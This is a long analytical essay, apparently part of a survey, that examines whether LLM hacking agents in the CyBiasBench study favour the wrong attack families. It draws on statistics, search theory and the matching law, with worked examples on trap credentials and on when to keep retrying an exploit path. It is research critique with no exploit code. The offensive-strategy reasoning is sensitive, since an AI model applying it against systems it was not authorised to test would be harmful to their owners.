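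Whether a preference is a bias also depends on the environment chosen to judge it. Lieder and Griffiths note that people can look biased in a laboratory because the task differs from the conditions to which their habits are adapted. A practice web shop full of weaknesses may likewise differ from the training material that shaped a model's habits, and outsiders can seldom inspect that material. This difference may explain a bad choice, but the choice is still bad for a user who wants the agent to test this particular shop. If the target is an opponent who learns, the best choice may be one that the opponent can't exploit, even if it would be wasteful against a fixed target.

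### Can resource rationality excuse any behaviour?

Lieder and Griffiths suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a violation of resource rationality, rather than of logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. By this definition, a model that answers one of Huang and colleagues' tasks wrongly may not be biased, because the right answer might have taken more computation to find than it was worth.

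Critics can object that this lets a defender excuse almost any behaviour by choosing the charges after seeing it, much as an observer who can choose the planner can make any goal fit. In the example of the front page, a charge of 1 for interpreting the page made the agent's habit a sensible choice instead of a mistake, but nothing in the agent's behaviour showed that this charge was correct. With a charge of 0.4, interpreting the page would have earned 4.6, and the habit would have been a mistake again.

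Anyone who defends a preference as optimal has to identify the resource limits that make it optimal and provide evidence for them. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes that the approach "requires us to be explicit about what those resources might be". Lieder and Griffiths go further and require a habit to be optimal under the agent's actual limits. They recommend measuring those limits separately, for example with a memory test. When that is impossible, they suggest judging a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain.

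The approach can also show that people choose poorly. In one kind of experiment, people watch moving dots and earn points for judging which way most of them are moving. Waiting for more evidence makes each answer more likely to be right but leaves time for fewer answers. Researchers calculated how long people should wait to earn the most points per second, and found that people wait longer than that. Limited time doesn't justify the extra waiting, because the calculation already includes it. The waiting could still be optimal if people care about something besides points, such as not being wrong, but that claim would need evidence.

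So the objection fails against the method as Lieder and Griffiths describe it, but it applies to careless uses of it. In a simple experiment, a researcher who is free to adjust the assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, and which strategies people can use, can usually make behaviour look nearly optimal. Lieder and Griffiths admit that mental limits are hard to measure, which can make their models hard to refute in practice. They are also inconsistent about the method's purpose. They call it a methodological device and deny that it is a new standard for assessing people's judgements, but their redefinition of bias uses it as such a standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives it a more modest role, as a source of testable hypotheses about where people depart from standard rationality.

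Some of the costs are easier to measure in LLM agents than in people, because a harness can record the time, money and tool calls an agent uses. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents whose apparent irrationality comes from limited memory. Memory limits are partly visible in LLM agents, since a researcher can check whether a failed attack was still in the prompt when the agent repeated it. Measuring how much the model can work out in a single step is harder. Still, the claim that costs justify a habit can be tested. In the example, the agent should drop its habit once interpreting the front page costs less than 0.5.

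### When one error costs more than another

A choice can look biased because the observer counts errors without weighing them. Suppose an attacking agent finds a credential, such as a password, that is genuine with probability 0.8. Otherwise it is a trap that the defender planted to expose intruders. A genuine credential is worth 10 to the agent, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If a trap costs 30, using the credential gains an average of

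0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2,

and the agent should use it. If a trap costs 50, the average is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2,

and the agent should leave the credential alone, although it is probably genuine.

If using a genuine credential gains V and using a trap loses C, using a credential has a positive expected value only when the probability that it is genuine exceeds C / (V + C). When V is 10, this threshold is 75 per cent for a C of 30 and about 83 per cent for a C of 50. A cautious agent that passes up four genuine credentials for every trap it avoids may therefore have judged the probability correctly, even though an observer who only counted errors would think it had an exaggerated fear of traps.

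Overestimating the probability of a trap can produce the same caution. An agent that faces a loss of 30 but puts the probability at 0.6 will also leave the credential alone, and so give up an average gain of 2. If the loss is 50, leaving the credential alone is the right choice anyway, so the overestimate does no harm. An agent that regularly made this error when the loss was 50 would have a cognitive bias, but its behaviour would still be optimal.

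The choice alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is accurate and has a lot to lose or is pessimistic and has less to lose, which is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by setting a fixed penalty for triggering a trap and telling the agent its size. If the test has no penalty, an agent that leaves the credential alone gives up 8 on average, so its caution is a mistake in the test, even if it would be sensible on a defended network.

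Whether a preference is a bias also depends on the agent's other options. If the agent could safely check the credential first, it would use only genuine ones and gain 8 on average, minus the cost of checking. When a trap costs 30, checking is better than using the credential straight away if the check costs less than 6. When a trap costs 50, checking is better than ignoring the credential if the check costs less than 8. An observer who compared only using and ignoring the credential would miss that checking was the best choice in these cases.

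Some mistakes are more harmful than others, and this may explain some human biases as well. People tend to overestimate how often extreme events happen, and Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this may be because they give priority to the most important possibilities when making decisions. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) cites an argument by Haselton, Nettle and Murray that many biases may have evolved because they improve people's overall fitness.

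### Telling a regular departure from noise

An agent may make a few bad choices by chance. If it picks between a better and a worse attack at random, the probability that it picks the worse one in at least eight of ten sessions is 56/1,024, or 5.5 per cent. If a researcher tests five such agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 25 per cent. A researcher who reported only the most striking agent would therefore often report a "bias" that disappears in further sessions.

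Huang and colleagues removed this kind of noise by setting the model to give its most probable answer each time, so any difference between the answers to their paired questions comes from the change in the question. But such a test doesn't measure how often the model would make the error when it samples its words at random, as it often does in normal use.

Choosing at random can also lower an agent's average reward. When people choose repeatedly between two options, they tend to choose each about as often as it wins. Suppose exactly one option wins in each round, and the better one wins 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always chooses the better option wins 70 per cent of rounds, while someone who matches the frequencies wins 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

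Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Vul and colleagues on how many times a person should imagine the outcome before deciding, if the aim is to earn the most in the time available. A person who imagines the outcome once, with realistic probabilities, and follows the result will predict each outcome exactly as often as it occurs. This matching is systematic and loses 12 rounds in 100, so it is a mistake by the standard of expected utility. Under resource rationality, it is a mistake only if the person would lose less by thinking longer than by losing those rounds.

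### The hot hand

Even a regular departure from the optimal choice may come from the researchers' own calculations. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested the belief in a "hot hand", the idea that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Twenty-six college players took shots, in most cases 100 each, from a distance at which each was expected to make about half. They hit 49 per cent of shots after at least three hits in a row and 45 per cent after at least three misses in a row. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers called belief in the hot hand "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

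Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found that this comparison contained a mistake. They illustrate it with a fair coin. Flip it three times, write down each flip that comes immediately after a head, and calculate the share of heads among the flips written down. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
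| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average share over the six sequences that have one is

(0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

not 1/2. The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips written down in the table are heads. The average is lower because it gives every sequence the same weight, however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than THT, which contributes a single tail.

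The same thing happens with basketball shots. A player who always has a 50 per cent chance of scoring, and takes 100 shots, can be expected to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The original researchers had used a difference of zero as their baseline. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure, the average difference rose from 3 points in favour of the hot hand to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA's 2015–16 season was 12 points more accurate than the median shooter.

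After the correction, 19 of the 25 players with enough data shot better after hits, although the difference was statistically significant for only five of them individually. Miller and Sanjurjo also shuffled the order of each player's hits and misses, much as Lim and colleagues shuffled the names of agents. The shuffled records contain the same distortion as the real one, so they can be compared fairly, and this comparison also supported the hot hand.

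The distortion is larger in shorter records. In a later study with 40 shots per player, Miller and Sanjurjo estimated it at 20 points, and correcting for it changed an apparent difference of −2 to +18. *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* (2017) notes the irony that the mistake involves the "law of small numbers", the belief that a short sequence should have the same proportions as a long one. Psychologists usually list this belief among the biases of the people they study.

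Players and coaches may still be biased about the hot hand. They may sometimes see one that isn't there, which Miller and Sanjurjo think is possible, "perhaps even likely", and they may also overreact to a real one. To show such a bias, researchers would have to compare the strength of people's beliefs with the size of the effect.

Studies of AI agents can run into the same problem, because a session is also a short sequence. Suppose an agent makes three attempts per session and chooses database injection half the time, at random. If a researcher calculates how often one database injection follows another in each session and then averages over sessions, the expected result is 5/12 rather than 1/2, so the agent would seem to avoid repeating itself even though its choices are random.

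Defenders also complicate the evidence from real basketball games. The 1985 study found that players did worse after several hits, but opponents have a reason to guard a successful player more closely. Miller and Sanjurjo report that this drop disappeared in later studies that controlled even partially for the defence and the position of the shot. Likewise, if an attacking agent does worse after a success, the defender's response could be the reason, and the agent's next choice may still have been a good one.

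## Whether a low success rate shows that a choice was wrong

In CyBiasBench, none of the five agents had its highest success rate in the attack family it used most. This is the best observational evidence so far that AI agents favour the wrong attacks, but an agent that divides its attempts perfectly among attack families can produce the same pattern.

### The case against the agents

Lim and colleagues used a program to decide whether each request had succeeded, based on the application's response, changes in login status and rules written for each application. A family's success rate is the share of its attempts that succeeded across an agent's 36 free-choice sessions. The last column of the table gives the number of tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) that each agent used per successful attempt.

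| Agent | Favourite family (share of attempts) | Success rate | Most successful family | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | information disclosure (31.5%) | 22.1% | file upload | 100% | 326,183 |
| Claude | information disclosure (25.3%) | 44.3% | changing an identifier | 57.1% | 166,620 |
| Kimi | database injection (23.9%) | 29.9% | file upload | 60.0% | 120,114 |
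| Gemini | database injection (22.7%) | 22.8% | changing an identifier | 60.0% | 790,925 |
| GLM | authentication bypass (21.6%) | 20.8% | file upload | 73.0% | 84,969 |

Codex looks worst because it put nearly a third of its attempts into an attack family where almost four in five failed. Its file uploads never failed, and its authentication bypass attempts succeeded 46.8 per cent of the time.

When each agent's families are ranked by success rate, its favourite comes fourth for Claude, fifth for Kimi, sixth for Codex and Gemini, and seventh for GLM. The average rank is 5.6, close to the 5.5 expected from picking one of the ten families at random. The agents' favourites therefore seem unrelated to which families worked best.

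If concentrating on a few families lowered success rates, sessions with higher entropy should have had higher success rates. Lim and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was +0.43 for Codex (p = 0.010) and between −0.22 and +0.12 for the other four agents, none of which had a statistically significant result. The Codex result is borderline, since the usual correction for five tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.01. Differences between the applications may also explain it, because an application with many kinds of weakness would encourage an agent to spread its attempts and would also let more of them succeed.

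The two agents with the lowest entropy, Gemini and Codex, used the most tokens per success. Lim and colleagues interpret this as the result of sending attempts to families that seldom succeed. However, GLM used the fewest tokens per success, although the family it chose most often ranked lowest. They explain that GLM made up for this by succeeding in several other families.

Tokens per success equals tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. Gemini used nine times as many tokens per success as GLM, but their average success rates per session were almost the same, at 31.7 and 30.2 per cent. If the rates over all attempts are similarly close, nearly all of the gap comes from tokens per attempt. Gemini may have read longer pages, or GLM may have used scanners that send many requests for few tokens, and neither would show that an agent chose the wrong family.

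### The next attempt may return less than the average

A success rate is an average over attempts that the agent has already made. Whether the agent should have made one more attempt in a family depends on the marginal return, which is what that extra attempt would have added. If f(n) is the expected number of successes from n attempts in a family, then

average return = f(n) / n

marginal return = f(n + 1) − f(n).

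In the basic bandit task the two are equal, because a slot machine pays out with the same probability however often someone plays it. A web application differs because it has a limited number of weak points.

The following example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what Codex did. Suppose an application has two upload forms, and an attack on each works once with certainty. It also has many pages where an attempt at information disclosure succeeds 22 per cent of the time. An agent with 40 attempts should attack both forms and spend the other 38 attempts on disclosure, for an expected

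2 × 1 + 38 × 0.22 = 10.36 successes.

This agent makes 95 per cent of its attempts in a family with a 22 per cent success rate, while its uploads succeed every time. No other plan would do better, even though its choices look as unrelated to success as those of Codex. If it had divided its attempts equally between the families, it would have expected only 6.4 successes (2 + 20 × 0.22). The success rate for uploads was 100 per cent only because the agent stopped after two, and it would have dropped to 10 per cent under the equal split.

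A bad plan can produce the same rates. If the application had 15 such forms and the agent attacked only two, its expected number of successes would still be 10.36, but attacking all 15 would have raised it to 20.5 (15 + 25 × 0.22). To tell the good plan from the bad one, an observer needs to know how many weak forms the agent left unattacked.

Returns can also fall because failures are informative. *Discrete Sequential Search* (1965) analyses the search for an object that lies in one of several regions. Suppose the object is in a given region with probability p, and each look there misses it with probability m even if it is there. Before the search begins, the probability that the nth look in that region will find the object is

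p(1 − m)mⁿ⁻¹.

If p is 0.6 for one region and 0.4 for another, and m is 0.5 for both, the first three looks in the first region have success probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.075. In the second region they are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. If every look takes the same effort, the searcher should alternate between the regions, because that takes the looks in descending order of probability. A searcher who looked in the first region again after one failure would have a 0.15 probability of success on the second look instead of 0.20.

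*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows how far the returns on spending can fall for security agents. It replayed the runs of an agent based on DeepSeek v4 Flash on 39 hacking challenges under different spending limits. The agent solved 76.1 per cent of them with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86.4 per cent with a limit of $2.10. The first $0.80 therefore added about 95 percentage points per dollar, and the next $1.30 about 8. These rates are rough because they are based on the limits, not actual spending. On a set of defensive investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the same model's score by less than one point.

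The rates in CyBiasBench also combine three applications with different weaknesses. An agent could choose the best available family on every application and still appear to neglect file upload in the totals.

### Rates based on few attempts

The family with the highest success rate may simply be one where the agent was lucky a few times. Suppose all ten families really succeed 30 per cent of the time, and an agent makes hundreds of attempts in its favourite but only three in each of the other nine. The favourite's rate will be close to 30 per cent. In each of the others, the probability that at least two of the three attempts succeed is 0.216. The probability that at least one of the nine shows a success rate of 67 per cent or more is therefore

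1 − 0.784⁹ = 0.89.

So the agent will usually seem to have overlooked a family twice as good as its favourite, although all ten are equally good.

Lim and colleagues do not give the number of attempts behind each rate, but each rate implies a minimum. A rate of 73.0 per cent, rounded to one decimal place, requires at least 37 attempts, with 27 successes. Claude's 57.1 per cent requires at least seven attempts. The 60.0 per cent of Kimi and Gemini could come from five attempts each, and Codex's 100 per cent could come from one. Luck is therefore a serious possibility for Codex, but it is a poor explanation for GLM, whose uploads succeeded more than three times as often as its attempts at authentication bypass.

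Many successes can also come from one flaw. The program that checks for success judges each request separately, so an agent that uploads ten files through the same weak form can have ten successes, a rate of 100 per cent. Another agent might try ten different pages for information disclosure and succeed on two, a rate of 20 per cent. Someone who wants the application repaired would prefer the second result because it reveals two flaws instead of one.

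Lim and colleagues also have a policy of excluding successes in one family, which is making a logged-in user's browser send a request. They still count attempts in that family, so those attempts can only lower the agent's success rate.

### Attempts that pay off later

An early attempt with almost no chance of success can still be worth making because of what the agent learns from it. Suppose an application has ten upload forms, one of which is unprotected. Finding it by trying the forms one by one takes five and a half attempts on average. If a single request could reveal which form is unprotected, the agent would need only two attempts, the request and one upload.

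If the request doesn't meet the test for a successful disclosure, the agent will have a success rate of 0 per cent for disclosure and 100 per cent for file upload. Both rates are misleading, because the request counted as a failure led to the successful upload. An agent that attempts uploads only when it has good reason to expect success will also have a high upload success rate, but that rate doesn't apply to the forms it skipped.

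Lim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by not counting most reconnaissance as attempts. But they do count attempts at information disclosure, and what those attempts reveal could help with a later attack of another kind. If so, the 22.1 per cent success rate understates what Codex gained from them.

Geiger and Barnett (1991), in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, describe such a case mathematically, using the example of digging for treasure. A digger knows the cost of removing each layer of earth and the probability that treasure lies just below it, and stops at the first find. The digger can reach a deep layer only after removing those above it. In one eight-layer example, the best plan starts with the layer that has the lowest probability of treasure for its cost. That layer costs 10 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, but 80 per cent of the time removing it opens the way to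 others, including one that costs 1 and has an 80 per cent chance. Removing the first layer and then, if possible, that second one finds treasure 74 per cent of the time at an average cost of 10.8.

### Cheap attempts can come before likely ones

When the digger can remove the layers in any order, Geiger and Barnett show that the best order depends on probability divided by cost. Suppose the first of two options has cost c₁ and success probability p₁, and the second has c₂ and p₂. The digger pays for the second only if the first fails, so the expected costs of the two possible orders are

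c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ and c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁.

The first order uses fewer resources on average exactly when p₁/c₁ is greater than p₂/c₂. If an option in a longer plan comes right before one with a higher ratio, swapping the two reduces the plan's average resource use, so the best plan tries the options from the highest ratio to the lowest.

Suppose a quick request takes 1 unit of effort and works 20 per cent of the time, while an upload takes 6 units and works 60 per cent of the time. Trying the request first, and the upload only if the request fails, takes 5.8 units on average (1 + 0.8 × 6). The reverse order takes 6.4 (6 + 0.4 × 1), so the request should come first even though it is less likely to work.

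The proof assumes that the searcher knows the probabilities and costs, stops at the first success and can choose any order, and that the result of one attempt does not change the odds or costs of another. Kadane and Simon (1975), in *Optimal Detection Search*, relaxed some of these conditions. They extended the approach to searches for a single hidden object, where each failure makes the other places more likely, and to searches with restrictions on their order. When the order is restricted, the searcher has to rank groups of attempts instead of single ones.

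The rule can fail when successes differ in value and the searcher may give up. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* considers boxes with different rewards and shows that a searcher following the best plan may never open a box with the highest ratio.

An agent in CyBiasBench did not have to stop after its first success, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But if an agent has a fixed token budget and wants as many successes as possible, successes per token are still a better guide than successes per attempt. At the rates for Codex, one upload produces as many successes on average as about four and a half disclosure requests (100 / 22.1). If an upload used more tokens than that many requests, because the agent had to prepare a file and check what happened to it, disclosure would produce more successes from the same budget, even if both success rates stayed constant. The published data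 give tokens only per session, so they don't show whether uploads used that many.

### The prompt asked for a systematic test

The free-choice prompts included an instruction to work "as systematically as possible" but none to achieve a high success rate. An agent could achieve a 100 per cent success rate by exploiting one known flaw and stopping, but that would be a very poor security test.

A careful tester also has to try attacks that will probably fail, because a failure is some evidence that the application is protected. No agent succeeded in more than 1.5 per cent of its command injection attempts or 4.5 per cent of its path traversal attempts. A tester who skipped those two types of attack would have a higher success rate but no evidence about whether the application was safe from them.

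This defence works better for Claude and GLM, which tried most of the families in an average session, than for Codex and Gemini, which tried fewer than half. An instruction to be systematic makes Codex's and Gemini's choices harder to defend. They might have ruled out some families through reconnaissance, especially on MLflow, where only some attacks can work. If they didn't, the families they never tried are better evidence of a mistake than the low success rates in the families they used most.

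### The matching law

Some readers may expect a sensible agent to keep moving its attempts towards whatever succeeds most often, until no family has a better success rate than another. Animals often behave roughly like this. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed the matching law, under which an animal's share of choices for an option equals that option's share of the rewards it obtains. If an animal chooses two options n₁ and n₂ times and receives r₁ and r₂ rewards from them, then

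n₁ / (n₁ + n₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂).

Rearranging this gives r₁/n₁ = r₂/n₂, so the average return is the same for both options. According to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, researchers have found this pattern in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans. Most studies find that animals choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts.

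The matching law differs from the habit of choosing each option about as often as it wins. If one option has a fixed 70 per cent chance of reward and another a fixed 30 per cent chance, their average rewards cannot be equal, so an animal can obey the law only by choosing one of them every time.

The five agents do not follow the matching law, since their success rates vary widely between families. But equal average returns usually don't produce the largest total. Suppose an animal has 40 minutes to collect berries from two patches. The first yields 6√x berries in x minutes, because the animal picks the easy ones first, and the second always yields one berry per minute.

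| Plan | Minutes in first patch | Minutes in second patch | Berries per minute in each | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average returns | 36 | 4 | 1 and 1 | 40 |
| Largest total | 9 | 31 | 2 and 1 | 49 |

After nine minutes in the first patch, the marginal return there has fallen to one berry per minute (the slope of 6√x is 3/√x), so the animal should leave. It therefore does best by spending more than three-quarters of its time in the patch with the lower average return.

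*Spatial Generalization in Operant Learning* describes melioration, a theory that could explain why animals end up with equal averages. According to the theory, they estimate the return from each option and shift towards those with above-average returns. In the example, an animal that started with the best plan would notice that the first patch had yielded twice as much per minute. It would stay there longer and longer until it was collecting nine fewer berries in total. Someone who advises Codex to move its attempts to file upload because of the 100 per cent success rate is recommending the same procedure.

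In some environments, following the matching law does produce the largest total reward. *The active time model of concurrent choice* notes that this happens in a common laboratory set-up where rewards become available at random intervals and wait until the animal collects them. It also happens when the marginal return is the same fraction of the average return for every option, because equal average returns then mean equal marginal returns. A defender who adapts can also bring an attacker's average returns closer together, but this is then a result of the contest between them.

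Matching may be a good quick rule even where it isn't optimal. Kubanek (2024), in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, simulated 9,000 situations with two to ten options, most of them with diminishing returns. Matching, which meant evaluating each option once and then dividing effort in proportion to the results, earned 90.2 per cent of the largest possible reward on average. A method that searched for the maximum needed at least 16 evaluations to do as well. With ten options, matching earned 85.3 per cent, while putting all the effort into the option that looked best earned 52.9 per cent. That ranking depends on the payoffs Kubanek chose, since putting all the effort into one option works better when returns do not diminish.

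### Data that could settle the matter

Some of the missing evidence is already in the data that Lim and colleagues released. The records include the order of requests in each session, the page each request went to, and whether it succeeded. Anyone could calculate from these how often the first, second or tenth attempt in a family succeeded on each application. If uploads stopped working after the first few, their high average success rate would not be a reason to try more.

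This calculation has a weakness. Agents choose when to continue, so a tenth upload attempt exists only in sessions where the agent had some reason to make ten. An experiment could avoid this by interrupting agents at random moments and randomly assigning the family of the next attempt. Comparing the success of these assigned attempts would estimate each family's marginal return at that point. The 450 steered sessions do not provide this estimate, because their prompts set a priority for the whole session, and the agents' average success rates fell under those prompts.

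Counting distinct flaws is fairly easy for Juice Shop, which tracks the challenges an attacker has solved. For the other applications, grouping successes by family and page would give a rough count. Measuring the tokens and time used by each attempt would require new sessions in which the harness recorded both for every command. When a command started a scan, the researchers would also have to divide its tokens and time among the scan's requests.

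With these measurements, a critic could make a much stronger case against Codex. The critic would have to show that, when Codex chose information disclosure again, another upload would have found more new flaws per token on average, counting any flaws that the upload made it possible to find later. The critic would also have to show that Codex's prompt contained evidence of this at the time. If Codex regularly chose disclosure under those conditions, its preference would be a bias, judged by the goal of finding as many flaws as possible within its budget.

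## Persistence after failure and against instructions

A preference looks more like a habit if the agent keeps to it despite a reason to stop. Lim and colleagues studied two such reasons, an instruction to put one attack family first (in the 450 steered sessions) and a failed attempt (in the 180 free-choice sessions). Persistence can be sensible in either case, since the instructed family may suit the target badly and a single failure may mean little.

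### Steering an agent towards one family

Each of the five agents ran nine sessions with each of the ten families as its priority, three per application. The prompt told the agent to look for places where that family might work and to test them first. It still listed all ten families and told the agent to use its own judgement and work systematically, so an agent that made half its attempts in other families was not clearly disobeying.

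Compliance is the requested family's share of the classified attempts in a session. The success rates in the table are averages over sessions.

| Agent | Compliance | Success rate, free choice | Success rate, steered | Change in tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.644 | 21.3% | 14.1% | +277% |
| Kimi | 0.621 | 25.7% | 20.0% | +41% |
| Claude | 0.533 | 32.4% | 30.7% | +47% |
| GLM | 0.470 | 30.2% | 29.4% | +4% |
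| Gemini | 0.240 | 31.7% | 18.1% | +75% |

An agent that ignored the requests would have an average compliance of 0.10, because the ten families' shares add up to 1 and the researchers requested each family equally often. Even Gemini's average compliance was more than twice that.

The agents complied more readily with requests for families they already used, an effect that Lim and colleagues call bias momentum. Across the 50 combinations of agent and family, the rank correlation between the free-choice selection rate and compliance was +0.529. How well a family had worked in the free-choice sessions did not significantly predict compliance (correlation −0.248, p = 0.083).

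Agents that concentrated on few families when they were free to choose did not necessarily comply less with instructions. Gemini was the narrowest agent and complied least, but Codex was also narrow and complied more than any other agent.

### Stubborn habit or sensible resistance

Lim and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of habit. In their view, an agent's usual mixture of attacks hinders it when it is prompted to do something else, which lowers its success rate.

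But the same results could come from agents whose free choices already suited the application. Steering would have made their choices worse, and low compliance would have limited the damage. The lower success of all five agents fits this reading at least as well. However, the drops for GLM and Claude are under two percentage points, and Lim and colleagues report no test of whether these drops exceed chance.

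The choice of which families to request also made a lower success rate likely. Three of the ten families almost never produced a counted success in the free-choice sessions: command injection, path traversal and the kind of request forgery whose successes the researchers exclude. The prompt requested one of these three in 135 of the 450 sessions, and obeying it in those sessions would lower an agent's success rate however good its judgement was.

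These poor requests are not the whole explanation. If Kimi had divided its attempts equally among the ten families and kept its free-choice success rate in each, it would have succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, almost the same as without steering. It actually succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the family rates pool all attempts while the session averages do not, but the gap is consistent with extra attempts in a family succeeding less often than early ones.

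If the agents had sensibly resisted bad requests, they should have complied more when the requested family of attacks tended to work. They did not, which is weak evidence against the second reading. It is weak because an agent asked for file uploads may attack two forms successfully and run out of forms, while an agent asked for command injection may try dozens of inputs and fail at all of them. Compliance would then be lower for file uploads than for command injection, even though only the file uploads worked.

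The number of openings can also produce the main correlation without any habit. Suppose an application has 40 places to try database injection, 10 to try file upload and 50 to try everything else. An agent with no favourites tries each place once, so database injection gets 40 per cent of its attempts and file upload gets 10 per cent. When the prompt requests a family, the agent tries each of that family's places five times and every other place once. Its compliance is then

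database injection: 200 / (200 + 60) = 0.77

file upload: 50 / (50 + 90) = 0.36.

The agent responded to both requests in the same way, but it would seem to resist file upload because it had seldom chosen that family before. Having few openings lowers both a family's selection rate and its compliance.

A better measure for this agent would be the ratio of attempts inside the requested family to attempts outside it. Steering raises this ratio from 40/60 to 200/60 for database injection and from 10/90 to 50/90 for file upload, a fivefold increase in both cases. Researchers could also compare the five agents on the same family and the same application, where they all face the same openings. If the agents that used the family most when free to choose still complied most, a shortage of openings could not be the reason. The released session records contain the data for both calculations.

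Besides changing the mixture of attacks, steering made Codex use nearly four times as many tokens per success. Its success rate fell by only a third, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. If its rate over all attempts fell by about as much as its session average, each attempt used roughly two and a half times as many tokens as before. Codex may have searched longer for places to try the requested family of attacks, which would again suggest that openings were scarce.

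### What the agents did after a failed attempt

In the free-choice sessions, Lim and colleagues checked whether the attempt after each failure stayed in the same family. The last column of the table gives the share of attempts that were part of a failure streak, meaning at least three failures in a row in one family.

| Agent | Switched family after a failure | Switched family after a success | Same family, same page after a failure | Attempts in failure streaks |
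|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 52.8% | 53.9% | 15.1% | 23.2% |
| Codex | 65.1% | 65.0% | 8.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini | 42.3% | 60.1% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| GLM | 49.4% | 58.8% | 15.2% | 32.1% |
| Kimi | 56.3% | 54.6% | 20.6% | 24.7% |

Claude, Codex and Kimi switched about as often after a failure as after a success. Gemini and GLM switched less often after a failure.

This pattern may make sense for an attacker, who gains little by exploiting the same flaw again but may need only a small correction after a failed attempt. It would look backwards in a bandit task, where a machine that has just paid out is more likely to be a good one. Gemini went back to the same page with the same kind of attack after a third of its failures. The categories record the page and the kind of attack but not what the request contained, so they don't distinguish a corrected attempt from an identical one.

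Some failure streaks occur by chance. Suppose an agent fails in 70 per cent of its attempts and makes 45 per cent of its next attempts in the same family, whatever happened before. The probability that a failure leads straight to another failure in the same family is q = 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315. A failure stands alone with probability (1 − q)² and belongs to a pair with probability 2q(1 − q)². The share of attempts in streaks of three or more is therefore

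0.7 × [1 − (1 − q)²(1 + 2q)] = 0.16.

So an agent that ignored its results could spend 16 per cent of its attempts in failure streaks without being especially stubborn. The formula gives 15 per cent with the rates measured for Codex, close to the actual 16, but 20 per cent with GLM's rates, well short of the actual 32.

The formula wrongly assumes that every family fails equally often. GLM's extra streaks could come from families that could not succeed on a particular application, or from tools that send many similar requests. GLM also favoured authentication bypass, and an attack on a login page can consist of many guesses, nearly all of which fail even when the attack is going well.

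### When another try is worth making

The right number of failures to accept depends on what each one reveals. Suppose a path into an application is exploitable with probability 0.5. If it is, each try succeeds with probability 0.3, and if it isn't, every try fails. An exploitable path produces k failures in a row with probability 0.7ᵏ, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the path is exploitable after k failures is

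0.5 × 0.7ᵏ / (0.5 × 0.7ᵏ + 0.5).

Multiplying this by 0.3 gives the probability that the next try succeeds.

| Failures so far | Probability that the path is exploitable | Probability that the next try succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.077 |

A short-sighted agent always chooses the path most likely to succeed on the next try. If an alternative path succeeds with probability 0.10 on every try, this agent leaves the first path after two failures, so an agent that fails there three times in a row has made one try too many by this rule.

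The answer depends on the starting guess. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 that the path is exploitable, under the same rule it should leave after four failures. An observer who doesn't know what the agent had reason to believe can't say which of the two was right.

The short-sighted rule is optimal here if the agent needs a single success and all tries cost the same. It omits what a success would be worth later. Suppose every success counts, a path that has worked once continues to work 30 per cent of the time, and the agent has ten tries left after its two failures. Moving to the alternative for good yields 1 success on average. If the agent makes one more try on the first path, stays there if it works and otherwise leaves, it can expect

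0.099 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) + 0.901 × (9 × 0.1) = 1.18 successes.

Repeating the calculation after each further failure shows that the agent should make up to three more tries and leave after five failures in all. Persisting makes sense because a success would reveal a path worth three times as much per try as the alternative.

The rule also leaves out the resources each try takes, the risk that repeated failures alert a defender, and anything a failed try reveals about other paths. It assumes every try on an exploitable path is equally likely to succeed. An agent that learns from an error message may have a better chance on its third try than on its first, while one that repeats the same request may have no chance.

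### Repetition when the odds are known

Bandit experiments avoid many of these complications because the experimenter sets the odds. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models played 64 bandit tasks of 50 rounds each, and every prompt included the full record of earlier choices and rewards.

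When the models had ten options and could reason in writing before each choice, the smallest tried 4 options on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 2.5. With 20 options, even the largest models tried just 45 per cent of them. The models mostly stopped trying new options after ten rounds and stayed with the best one they had found so far, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness.

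The researchers also ran a standard learning rule that adds a bonus to options the player has seldom tried. It had clearly lower regret than the models, though it started with the same information and had the same number of rounds. Leaving options untried can be reasonable in a short task, but this fair comparison shows that the models' greediness was a mistake. Nobody has yet shown the same for the agents in CyBiasBench.

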